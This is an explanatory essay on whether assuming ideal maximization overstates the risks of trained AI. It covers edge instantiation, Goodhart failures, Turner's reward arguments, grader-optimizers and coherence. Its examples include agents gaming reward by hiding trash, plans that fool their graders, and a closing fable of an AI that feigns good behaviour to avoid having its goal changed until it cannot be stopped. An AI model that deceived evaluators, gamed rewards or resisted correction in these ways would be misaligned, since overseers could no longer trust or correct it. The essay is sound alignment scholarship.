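# Whether assuming maximal optimization overstates the risks of trained AI systems

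## What unbounded analysis assumes and which failures it predicts

In unbounded analysis, researchers work out what a program would do with unlimited computing power, usually because nobody knows how to write a version that would run on a real machine. Researchers used this method in some of the early theory of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. They concluded that the program would find the highest-scoring course of action possible, and that its designers would never have accepted that course. Most AI systems today are neural networks that acquire their behavior through training, and it is far from obvious that they look for a highest-scoring course of action at all. Critics therefore argue that the predicted disasters result from assuming perfect search, and that trained systems will not cause them. Defenders argue that systems get closer to perfect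 search as they become more capable, so engineers should design for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the method in *Unbounded analysis*. His main example is a program, described by Claude Shannon in 1950, that could solve chess in principle by searching every line of play to its end, though it is useless in practice. He argues that such exercises are worthwhile because someone who could not solve a problem even with unlimited computing power does not yet understand what work the problem requires, and faster hardware will not help.

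### The argmax agent and its other idealizations

The agent in these analyses considers every possible plan and carries out the one with the highest score. If $A$ is the set of plans, $U$ the scoring function and $E[U \mid a]$ the score the agent expects from plan $a$, then it chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} E[U \mid a],$$

where "arg max" means the plan at which the expected score is largest. Hence the name argmax agent.

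The standard example is AIXI, a mathematical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Yudkowsky (2015) compares it to the perfect rolling sphere of a physics exercise. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations and rewards, gives simpler hypotheses exponentially more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) notes that no computer can run it, but theorists still use it as an upper limit, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) does for a measure of intelligence that averages reward over all computable environments.

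Unlimited computing power is only one of the ways in which such agents depart from reality. Yudkowsky keeps it apart from a group of assumptions that he labels "unrealism":

- the agent knows its environment perfectly;
- it can simulate that environment in full;
- the world waits while it computes each move;
- a sealed boundary separates it from the world, so that only sensory inputs and motor outputs pass through.

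*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) criticizes the assumption of a sealed boundary between an agent and its environment. It objects that in traditional models the agent acts on its environment from outside and doesn't need to reason about itself.

AIXI shows that a model can make some of these assumptions without the others. It starts out not knowing its environment and has to learn, so it lacks perfect knowledge, the first assumption on the list. But it still acts in turns and is sealed off from its environment. *Unbounded analysis* says that nobody has a solution, even with unlimited computing power, once that boundary is removed and the agent could take a drug or drop an anvil on its own head. A critic can therefore be right about the boundary without challenging the assumption of perfect search, which is the one in dispute here.

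Yudkowsky concedes that the method has drawbacks. Nobody can run the code, so some conceptual and factual errors go uncaught. An analyst can also simplify away what made the problem hard. His example is an agent deciding whether to build a successor. If the agent can simulate the successor exactly, the analysis skips the problem of how to trust a mind one cannot fully predict. The same worry applies to assuming perfect search. If real systems avoid extreme plans because their search is limited, an analysis that assumes unlimited search leaves out the reason they avoid them.

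### Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse

The *proxy* is the measure used to select or train a system, and the *true objective* is what its designers want. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly the system is selected for high proxy scores. It rises when designers compare more candidates or train for longer. Suppose a school wants pupils to learn, so it hires teachers by their pupils' exam marks. Mild pressure probably favors good teachers, but heavy pressure may favor those who drill past papers and teach nothing else.

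Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording doesn't specify how much optimization pressure it takes or how bad the result is. A *Goodhart failure* is the more specific case where selecting harder on a proxy measure stops improving the true objective or makes it worse.

People easily confuse the *optimizer's curse*, a statistical effect, with Goodhart's law. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, described it for decision analysts who estimate the value of several alternatives and pick the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to be picked when its value is overestimated. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces an example from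 their paper. Three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 on average. With a hundred such options, the average overestimate would be about 2.5.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards what one would have expected before the analysis. It works if the chooser knows roughly how large the errors are and cares about the true value. An argmax agent whose score is the proxy itself has no estimation error to correct, because the extreme plan really is the best one by that score. The error is in the score its designers specified.

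Showing that the chosen option will fall short of its score is also weaker than showing that it will do harm. Suppose the options' true values and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. On average, half of the winner's score is then real, however many options are compared. Comparing more options widens the average gap between the winner's score and its true value, but it also raises the average true value. A Goodhart failure requires a further condition, such as much larger errors among the extreme options, or plans that score well by causing damage the proxy ignores. The argument for catastrophe depends on plans of the second kind.

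### Edge instantiation

Edge instantiation is Yudkowsky's name for the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be an extreme case that its designers would reject. In *Edge instantiation*, he hypothesizes that, for advanced agents, most scoring functions people might write or teach have their maximum at a "weird extreme" of the space of solutions, and that most simple repairs move the maximum to another extreme. He does not claim that the problem is unsolvable.

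Yudkowsky's first example responds to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, which *Magical Categories* quotes. Hibbard suggested that machines could learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that engineers could then hard-wire the result as the values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful enough system would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. This example considers only faces, and its reasoning does not depend on malice or a random misreading. If the score counts smiling faces and the system has an amount of matter $M$ to make them from, it can make $M/s$ faces of size $s$. The count is highest when $s$ is as small as the recognizer will accept.

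Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, warned more generally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system optimizing a function of $n$ variables, where the objective depends on only $k$ of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. It won't always do so. Face size goes to an extreme because smaller faces free up matter for more faces, but the optimizer has no reason to move a variable that has no such link to the score, through shared resources or otherwise.

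In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that a network can learn to tell a tiny smiley from a human face, and that it is contradictory to imagine a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to see the difference. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk by Nate Soares, then the institute's director, answers the charge of contradiction by separating a system's model of the world from its objective function. A machine may know exactly what people mean by happiness and use that knowledge to pursue a score that rewards something else. But this distinction does not settle Hibbard's point about recognition, because what a particular trained recognizer scores highly is a question of fact.

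The second example comes from the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and floods the workshop. In the crudest version, the agent's score rises with the amount of water, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four. Designers who notice this might forbid the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material. Yudkowsky replies that the agent could stay under the limit by building other agents, which build more agents that flood the workshop. The limit rules out one extreme plan, so the agent picks the plan with the next-highest score.

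A more careful designer gives the agent a score of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. This goal looks modest because extra water earns nothing, but the agent can never be certain of success. It maximizes its *expected* score, which here equals the probability of success. Suppose that pouring four buckets and shutting down succeeds with probability 99.9%, since something might leak or somebody might take water out. If building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron raises that probability to 99.99%, the argmax agent builds them.

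The gain of 0.0009 decides the broom's choice only because its score counts nothing against it. Soares gives the apprentice a fuller scoring function, which subtracts 10 points for a flooded workshop and a million for a death. By that measure, a certain flood would lose more than ten thousand times as many points as the extra certainty gains. The problem therefore requires both a score that omits things people value and a drive to raise that score even slightly whenever there are resources to spare. Soares assumes a limited search, in which the broom runs a "sorta-argmax" that looks through as many actions as time allows and takes a relatively good one.

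*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* extends the point to an agent with a fixed target. The post grants that Russell's claim is not immediately obvious when the target is an ordinary value, and then takes an agent that should keep a quantity $v$, say the output of a widget factory, at 15. Give it the score $-(v-15)^2$ and the expected score splits into two parts:

$$E[-(v-15)^2] = -\mathrm{Var}(v) - (E[v]-15)^2.$$

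Ordinary work improves the second part by bringing the average to 15. The first part improves as the variance of $v$ shrinks, and in an unpredictable world the way to shrink it is to gain control over whatever causes the fluctuations, including spare capacity, supply chains and eventually people who might interfere.

A designer could instead build an agent that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. That agent has no reason to prefer the flood, but it would accept the flood too. Yudkowsky argues that if even one stage of its reasoning ranks plans by some other standard, such as how little disk space they use, the agent could end up with the extreme plan. It might also meet its threshold by building a second agent that does maximize. He therefore thinks designers need a score that covers everything people value, a reliable way to limit optimization at every stage, or an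 agent that avoids large impacts. Quantilizers are agents designed to limit optimization by picking at random from the top-scoring fraction of ordinary actions.

He states two premises. The first is the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom (2012) formulated in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If this were false, a sufficiently intelligent agent might arrive at what its designers meant, whatever they had written. The second is the *complexity of values*, the claim that everything people value has no short, exact description. If it had one, designers could write it out in full, and the highest-scoring plan would be the one they wanted.

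Yudkowsky's argument also assumes throughout that some process in the system compares options by a score and takes one from very near the top, though he does not list this as a premise. An argmax agent does this by definition.

### What training selects

Nobody writes the broom's program into a neural network. Developers start with a network whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters $\theta$. They measure how well its outputs score on training tasks, and an algorithm called gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps that improve the score. If $J(\theta)$ is the training score, the process moves roughly towards

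$$\arg\max_{\theta} J(\theta).$$

Training searches over parameters, whereas the argmax agent searches over plans. When training ends, the parameters stay fixed, and the network turns each input into an output through a set sequence of arithmetic. This rule from situations to actions is the trained *policy*. The policy may itself perform a search, if searching earned high scores in training. It may equally consist of habits and rules of thumb that did well on the training tasks, with no representation of the score.

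MIRI uses evolution as an analogy. Natural selection selected brains strictly for genetic fitness, yet people do not pursue genetic fitness as an end. They value love, food and beauty, which correlated with survival and reproduction in the ancestral environment, and they use birth control. Soares expects gradient descent to similarly produce a powerful optimizer whose goal matches the designers' objective in training but departs from it when new options appear. He therefore separates the goal of the training process from the goal of its product, but he still expects the product to optimize for something, which the critics doubt.

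A policy that does no search can still implement an extreme solution, because the training process may have found that solution. Soares mentions an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a simple evolutionary algorithm had to produce an oscillating circuit. The winning design used the circuit tracks on the motherboard as a radio and replayed an oscillating signal from the test device, without using the chip's capacitor. Selection among candidate circuits had found a solution outside the range the designers had in mind, even though the circuit itself did no planning.

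The objection to unbounded analysis is that it predicts disasters by assuming an agent that examines every plan and takes the top one, and training does not build that agent. A trained policy may do what worked in training without ever searching for the highest-scoring plan. On this view, the molecular smiley faces result from taking the arg max over all plans, and nobody should expect a real system to find them.

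Defenders of unbounded analysis reply that the ideal case shows how behavior tends to change as systems become more capable. A more capable system considers more options and misses fewer chances to raise its score, so its behavior may depend less on the quirks of its algorithm and more on what the score rewards. A design that is safe only because the system searches badly would then fail as the search improves.

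## Arguments that real agents do not search for the highest score

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, disputes that trained systems come to resemble the argmax agent as they improve. In essays from 2022, he argues that a system trained on reward need not pursue reward, and that an agent can plan well without searching for the highest-scoring plan. Several alignment researchers replied in public comments, and most accepted part of his argument but disagreed with him about how much it matters.

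### What reward does in training

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number, called the reward, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the system's parameters. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that the trained system need not pursue reward at all, although textbooks often describe it as learning to maximize reward.

The algorithm REINFORCE, one of those he discusses, shows why. Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$. If the network takes that action and a reward $R$ follows, the algorithm makes the change

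$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction that makes the action more likely. Reward enters only as a multiplier. A large reward makes the network much more likely to do the same thing in similar situations, but the network doesn't receive $R$ as an input and may have no representation of it.

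Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as recognizing trash and grabbing it. If the robot later works out that the button causes its reward, it could seize the button, but Turner sees no reason why it would, since no thought about the button has ever been rewarded. A robot that cares about tidying might even avoid the button, because it could predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and ignores trash.

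One reply is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers with the same comparison to evolution that MIRI uses and adds a second argument. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the environment. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. All three aims earn the same training score, so the score alone is no reason to expect the agent to want reward.

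Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, questioned the "if and only if" because real reward signals contain mistakes. Suppose the trainer sometimes presses the button when the room looks tidy but the trash is under the rug. A policy of doing whatever earns a press will then collect more reward than a policy of tidying, and gradient descent will tend to favor it. Turner answered that a higher score is a reason to expect such a policy but does not explain how training would produce it. That is true, but his argument about red objects still fails once the reward stops matching the task during training.

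Christiano's argument also leaves a gap, because a robot can gain reward from the trainer's mistakes by learning to push trash under rugs, without knowing that the reward button exists. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward, whether or not it represents reward internally. The robot makes that choice where it has learned a trick, but it might not do so anywhere else, so it may not meet this definition.

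Theorems guarantee that some algorithms eventually learn the policy with the most reward. Value iteration, for example, estimates how much reward can follow from each state and passes high estimates back to the states that lead there. Turner remarks that if such guarantees applied to people, everyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. Real agents don't meet the conditions for these guarantees, such as trying every action at least once, because an agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

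Turner also argued in the comments that an agent could steer its own training. In his example, an agent that has earned 1 point for each raspberry faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100 points. It can keep the blueberry from changing what it likes by never entering the maze. But an agent that could foresee that change could presumably foresee the 100 points too. It would stay out only if its choices already followed a learned taste for raspberries rather than predicted reward, which is what Turner needs to show.

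### Gwern's objection

The pseudonymous writer Gwern called Turner's essay harmful. He said that its argument covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, and that humans and language models do optimize reward. Turner had restricted the argument in 2023 to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without building a separate model of the environment. Gwern replied that the argument fails even for these methods, because a network trained this way may contain a model of the environment and use it to pursue reward.

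He illustrates this with a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly reverses the habit. The same algorithm can also train a recurrent network, which has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. After the reward moves, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches. It does so without any change to its parameters, because it has learned to treat a run of failures as a sign that the reward has moved.

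Model-free training, in which the algorithm makes no plans, can therefore produce an agent that tracks reward. But the second network received its rewards as an input and was trained on a task where tracking them helped, so the result doesn't show what a language model learns from training on many tasks. Gwern says the result depends on the environment, the data and the amount of computing power. His evidence for language models is that they game their rewards, a behavior that Turner has since interpreted differently.

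Turner has partly changed his view on language models. In 2022 he asked why an agent early in training would think about reward at all, any more than about the color of the walls. In a note on the essay, he says that by 2025 he had realized he had overlooked how language models are trained. Developers first train them to predict large amounts of text, and only then apply reinforcement learning. By that stage the model can already produce thoughts about rewards and graders, and training on human feedback may well strengthen them. He now considers the question an empirical one.

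Evidence from humans also doesn't settle whether agents trained with reward come to seek it. Turner accepts that some people care strongly about reward and many care about it weakly. He guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Christiano doubts that humans are evidence either way, because human brains seem to do much besides learn from reward.

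### Agents that aim for a high rating

An agent with no interest in its training reward might still plan by searching for the highest score on some measure of its own. Turner and Garrett Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, consider a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them, for example by how many diamonds each would produce. They call the actor a grader-optimizer if a high rating is its main or only aim. If engineers succeed in building such an actor, it will look for plans that the grader overrates, whatever the grader is supposed to measure.

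The grader can be a rule for rating plans rather than a machine that the actor could tamper with. For example, the rule could rate a plan as highly as Albert Einstein would after thinking about it for a while. The actor then looks for a plan that would fool Einstein, even though he is not alive to evaluate it.

Turner and Baker illustrate the problem with the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. She can make him care about doing what she would *evaluate* as hard work and good behavior (evaluation-child), or about hard work and good behavior themselves (value-child). At first the two boys act alike. But evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting a mental model of his mother, and he finds that it gives slightly better ratings to plans that keep him near the gym teacher, on whom his mother has a crush. He starts working a little less and spending more time near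 the teacher. When he becomes much more intelligent, he finds that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, makes the model return "10 million" instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to look for the symbols, because drawing them isn't hard work.

According to Turner and Baker, argmax over all plans has the same effect because it makes the optimizer's curse as strong as possible. The number of plans grows exponentially with their length, so ten possible actions at each of 100 steps give $10^{100}$ plans. But under the assumptions of Smith and Winkler's example, the winning plan's average error would rise only from 2.5 with a hundred plans to about 21 with this many. The argument therefore requires some plans to produce far larger errors, as the blackboard symbols do. Correcting the ratings for expected error would not remove such plans,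 since a wide enough search would also find the places where the correction is wrong.

Turner and Baker think the simplicity of the goal hardly matters. They expect a superintelligent actor to exploit a grader for petting dogs or playing tic-tac-toe as surely as one for human values. Yudkowsky's case for edge instantiation depends partly on human values being too complex to write down. If Turner and Baker are right, a short and exact description of what people want would not be enough, because the agent would still need a way to judge which plans satisfy it, and its search would find the errors in that judgment.

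Turner credits the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger with an exception to the argument. Argmax has nothing to exploit in a grader that gives 1 to a single plan its designers wrote out in full and 0 to everything else. Turner accepted this and limited his claim to plans that the designers could not have specified themselves, which are the plans people would want a superintelligent planner for.

Christiano also objected that if the grader is a procedure inside the agent's head, a plan that fools it need not be dangerous to carry out. If the grader is a person or device out in the world, an agent could fool it by acting on the world, perhaps dangerously. Turner replied that he meant a grader inside the agent's head, and that rating plans is harder in the real world than in a video game because so much more can happen. This explains why errors are likely but not why they would cause harm. Turner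 says elsewhere that running argmax over a person's own values would probably produce a garbage plan in which the person lies twitching on the floor. That failure is much less alarming than a galaxy of molecular smiley faces. An overrated plan would be catastrophic only if it were also an effective way of gaining power or resources.

### Whether the fault lies in the design

Turner wrote a sequel, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), because he felt that many readers had missed his point. He argues that the problem of agents fooling their graders comes from a particular design, not from alignment in general. In this design, developers build an actor that tries to fool a grader, then hope that the grader won't be fooled. He compares this to building a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast. He is about 95 percent confident that nobody will train a grader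 that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90 percent confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, was less pessimistic about graders. A grader given only a finished plan to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond is unlikely to identify the plan's purpose. A better grader would also be given the reasoning that produced the plan. Shah argued that a grader need not be perfect so long as the actor can't find its remaining errors. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, noted that charitable funders already judge proposals from people who want their money, and respond by making their evaluations harder to fool. Turner agreed that funders should do this when such applicants exist, but he saw no reason to create them.

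One of the graders in the first essay is a group of enhanced humans who think about a plan for 5,000 years before rating it. Turner and Baker expect some plan to contain a sequence that impairs the humans and makes them give it an enormous rating. Dai said he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI helpers without looking at the plan, then return an error if he still felt unsafe. Turner replied that this works only if the whole procedure is a perfectly robust function from plans to ratings. But an evaluator who can refuse to read a plan has an extra defense, so Turner's table of failures may understate what a careful grader could do.

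Christiano's main reply was that refusing to build systems that search for high-scoring plans is fine if planning turns out not to help, or if everyone can be persuaded to avoid it and trained systems don't learn it internally. Otherwise, he wrote, someone has to work out how to get the benefits of planning safely. Turner answered that he objected to giving an agent a high rating as its goal, not to planning itself. He thought an agent could plan in order to get diamonds without wanting its plans to score well.

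### Planning with a short list

Turner says he considers at most three plans in most planning sessions. His choice depends mostly on the learned habits and quick judgments that bring those three to mind. If he picks whichever of five outings with his brother sounds most fun, he has used a score, but he isn't a grader-optimizer. He would be one if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun.

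Turner's essay *Alignment allows imperfect decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022) describes how an agent might make decisions without searching for the highest-scoring plan. Turner treats a value as a collection of learned influences on decisions. Someone who values candy might have thousands of these, including tendencies to reach for candy when they see it and to salivate when they hear the word. If one of them disappeared, the person would still like candy. An agent that uses argmax to choose the highest-scoring of all possible plans is more fragile, because it can end up choosing a single plan that its scoring function overrates.

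Turner sketches code for the planner of an agent that values diamonds. The planner starts with a plan to do nothing, samples five possible changes, and adopts the first one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement. The agent never lists every plan, but it does compare plans by a number, and a thousand rounds would let it examine up to 5,000 changes. Turner distinguishes an agent that uses scores to get diamonds from one that gets diamonds for the sake of the scores. Separately, the length of the search affects how likely either agent is to come across a plan that it badly overrates.

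Shah replied that considering only two or three plans does not in itself make an agent safe, because those plans are not random. A chess master may compare only three moves, but thousands of earlier games have shaped which three come to mind. Shah asked how the agent came up with its plans. If they closely resemble plans that people have tried before, that would help for a while, but people will eventually want new ones. If the agent draws them from a safe set, somebody has to specify the set and explain why the agent stays inside it. If nothing has selected the plans strongly, the agent probably isn't very capable.

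Dai observed that people reach dangerous ideas even with limited search, as when they fall for scams, join cults or invent destructive ideologies. Turner replied that in most of these cases other people had deliberately shaped the ideas to win converts. Dai thought many of the ideas had come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions. In response, Turner said he now thought dangerous thoughts were more common than he had assumed, although he didn't think this affected his main argument.

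The disagreement is partly about quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose each plan an agent considers has an independent probability $p$ of being one that would fool it into a disaster. The chance of meeting at least one such plan among $n$ is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is one in a million, a person who considers three plans runs a risk of about three in a million, while an agent that considers a million plans runs a risk of about 63 percent. Dai had a similar worry, that an AI as competent as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and among stranger ideas.

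Turner answers that $p$ is not fixed, because an agent can choose what to think about. For example, a diamond-valuing agent can predict that imagining in detail a superintelligence that is trying to manipulate it would not lead to diamonds, and it can work on its manufacturing methods instead. Charles Foster made a similar point in a comment on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*. An agent that considered generating every plan and taking the top-rated one would predict that the chosen plan would fool its own grader, so it would reject the method. The argmax agent is therefore a poor model of a reflective agent, which can reason about its own thinking and so has a reason to keep its search away from its blind spots.

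This works to the extent that the agent can predict where its blind spots are. Turner imagines Nate Soares raising a version of this problem, objecting that a system implicitly considers more options as it gets smarter, so the curse returns. Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds would not want to become smarter in a way that deluded it about diamonds. He accepts that the agent would then have to solve something like an alignment problem for its own successors, and he expects it to succeed.

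Shah gives an example that is harder to answer, in which a diamond-making AI discovers a cheaper process that leaves slight impurities. At its scale even a saving of 0.001 percent is enormous, so it has to decide whether the product still counts as diamond. Each cheaper process can raise another borderline case, and by searching for savings the agent can end up unintentionally searching for errors in its concept of diamond. Turner replied that the agent would want to avoid such errors, and Shah asked what standard they would be judged against. Reflection can help an agent act on the concept it has, but if that concept already differs from what its designers meant, the agent has no reason to see a mistake.

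### How an agent decides and how it came to decide that way

Evaluation-child and value-child differ in how they decide, but neither story includes how the mother produced the child she wanted. Turner and Baker say that her two options are unrealistic. Shah asked why she wouldn't get an "almost-value-child" instead, a boy who values challenging work, enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. He never tries to fool his mother, but her training gave him a slightly different value from the one she intended, and he pursues it with all his ability.

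An agent trained to make diamonds can also learn the wrong value. If the trainers mistake a picture of diamonds for the real thing and reward the agent for producing it, they strengthen its tendency to make pictures. If the agent's successful plans all involved the thought of pretty, transparent rocks, it may come to value those, and a powerful enough version would fill the universe with clear quartz. A wrong value and the competence to act on it are enough to cause this, even though the agent isn't a grader-optimizer and doesn't run argmax over all plans.

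Turner accepts that bad values are dangerous. He wrote in the comments that value-child would kill people if he had bad values, and the third essay says the same of a superintelligent agent that cares about paperclips. But he disputes that small imperfections lead to disaster. One student cares slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, and both do well at school. People love their mothers for years without having an exactly correct form of that value. Shah agreed that losing a few of the influences that make up a value would do little harm, but he was concerned about influences that point at the wrong thing. The student examples don't address that concern, because both students value something close to what their school wants.

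The two kinds of agent place different demands on their designers. A grader-optimizer needs a grader that soundly rates every plan it will ever find, even after it becomes far more intelligent than its makers. Value-child needs feedback good enough to instill the right values during training, and afterwards he applies them himself. Shah accepted this difference but thought it smaller than it looks, because trainers who can't tell a picture of a diamond from a real one will instill the wrong value. They therefore need much of the same ability to judge what an agent has done. He also didn't assume that an agent's values would survive a large increase in its intelligence. He suspected that many people would seriously damage themselves if they could edit their own brains.

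Training can therefore still carry out the search that Turner removes from the agent's thinking, as happened with the evolved radio circuit. In an intermediate case, training may instill a rough value and an ability to plan, and the agent's planning then explores options that never arose in training. Because real agents don't run argmax, critics of unbounded analysis can reject argmax as a description of how such agents think. They can also reject the inference from "training selects for reward" to "the agent wants reward". But neither point shows that selection was weak or that it favored the right thing.

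Turner's argument implies that an agent is not guaranteed to find the molecular smiley faces. A trained planner would have to think of them, and its learned values would have to include faces the size of a molecule.

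## Arguments that growing capability leads towards the ideal maximizer

Defenders of unbounded analysis argue that real systems will act more and more like the argmax agent as they become more capable, even if none of them ever runs argmax. A more capable planner will think of more options, including ones that today's trained planners may never think of, such as molecular smiley faces. Some defenders expect this convergence because making a powerful agent takes heavy optimization, and others because agents that hold back will lose to agents that don't. Yudkowsky also argues, as a point of engineering that doesn't depend on a forecast, that nobody should build a system that would do harm if it had more power.

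### Optimization during construction and afterwards

In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky and Bagiński argue that an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will probably have undergone strong and general optimization. Yudkowsky put the probability at 75 percent. Developers may have no practical way to build such an agent without optimizing it heavily. If they do find a way, the agent may later optimize itself.

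The thesis fails only if both routes fail. If the routes were independent and each had an even chance of succeeding, the thesis would have a probability of $1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. They probably aren't independent, since developers careful enough to avoid heavy optimization would also try to stop the agent from optimizing itself. On the second route, *The Problem* argues that AI systems can change themselves faster and more fundamentally than people can. It notes that the human birth canal could widen only so much before it interfered with walking, which limited the evolution of larger brains.

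The thesis has an exception, which Yudkowsky and Bagiński call KANSI. In this case, developers apply a lot of computing power to algorithms they already know, and then somehow stop the resulting system from modifying itself or building other agents. Yudkowsky and Bagiński think stopping it would be harder, because that requires either a system that accepts such restrictions or developers who can enforce them.

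It isn't obvious whether a large neural network belongs to the exception. Gradient descent is a known algorithm, and developers do use a lot of computing power to run it. But it is also an optimization process, and it produces networks whose workings nobody designed. One participant in an online discussion would have given the thesis a probability of more than 95 percent, arguing that nobody finds a powerful agent by accident. The same person thought the exception was an instance of the rule, because known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network, are already highly optimized.

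A reader of the thesis on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, traced the confusion to two meanings of "highly optimized". It could mean that strong selection shaped the agent, or that selection pushed the agent towards being a general optimizer itself. Dijkstra's algorithm and the evolved radio circuit, which does no planning, are highly optimized only in the first sense. The thesis is most plausible in the first sense, but it is then little help in predicting whether the agent will behave like an ideal maximizer.

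Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* tries to fill this gap. Suppose an agent would rather be in San Francisco than Berkeley, in San Jose than San Francisco, and in Berkeley than San Jose. If it starts in Berkeley and pays $50 for each taxi ride, three rides bring it back to Berkeley with $150 less. Programmers would want to correct this, training would tend to penalize it, and the agent might notice that it was wasting money. None of this requires knowing any decision theory. Mathematical results show that an agent with no such inconsistencies acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some score.

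The argument allows for some incoherence, because perfect coherence would take too much computing power. For example, an agent might judge a theorem unlikely but judge the theorem and a helpful lemma together more likely, because the lemma suggests a proof. Logically, the combination can't be more probable than the theorem alone. Arbital claims that people won't be able to predict an inconsistency that would set back the agent's goals, because any inconsistency easy enough for them to find would also be easy enough for the agent to remove.

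Shah objected that any behavior maximizes some score. For example, an agent that twitches at random maximizes a score that gives 1 to the exact history containing those twitches and 0 to every other history. Dai proposed repairing the argument by counting only the differences between outcomes that some optimization process might select for. Nothing selects for one exact sequence of twitches, so the trivial score no longer qualifies. But the repaired argument depends on what training, programmers and the agent itself select for, which can't be determined by mathematics.

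AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* considers what would make an agent more coherent. An agent could reform its own preferences, the process that creates it could favor coherence, or coherent agents could have an advantage over others. This force may be weak, and it doesn't determine the agent's goal. An agent that wants to finish today's accounts and then stop can be perfectly coherent. A coherent agent becomes dangerous only if its goal gives it a reason to acquire resources or resist interference.

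### What happens when options widen

Yudkowsky uses the term *context change* for the point at which a system goes from beneficial to harmful because it has become more capable. He illustrates it with a fable about programmers who train an AI to make people smile, in which the AI's decision procedure stays the same throughout. While the AI is weak, it can make people smile only by performing its tasks well. Once it controls some simple robots, it discovers that tickling works too, and the programmers block that method. By the time it learns about heroin, it understands people well enough to know that the programmers would object and change its goal, so it behaves reassuringly until they can no longer stop it.

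The first half of the fable has a simple mathematical core. Let $A_1$ be the plans available to the weak system and $A_2$ a larger set that contains all of them. If $U$ is the score, then

$$\max_{a \in A_2} U(a) \geq \max_{a \in A_1} U(a),$$

because the old best plan is still available. The designers' true objective has no such guarantee. The plan that is best by $U$ in the larger set can be far worse for them than the old one, and tests confined to $A_1$ would not reveal this.

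This version assumes that the system picks one of the best plans available to it. A system that mostly repeats what worked in training could have access to heroin and never consider using it. More computing power also doesn't always lead to better plans. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* points out that tic-tac-toe is too small for extra search to help, and that a somewhat stronger searcher is no better at finding a single hidden peak on a flat plain. The argument requires what Arbital calls a rich domain, where further search keeps finding improvements. One of Arbital's examples is human psychology, which is the relevant domain for a system scored by people.

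Deception, the second half of the fable, requires much less search. A system needs to know that people are testing it, to have aims that extend beyond the test, and to see that passing would serve them. The philosopher John Danaher had raised the objection that rigorous testing in a constrained environment should show whether an AI is safe. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a con man who hopes to steal ten billion dollars on Wednesday. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday proves nothing, because he will hand them over just as an honest man would. In terms of probability,

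$$\frac{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{deceptive})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{honest})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{deceptive})}.$$

If both kinds of system are almost certain to pass, the last fraction is close to 1 and the test changes nothing.

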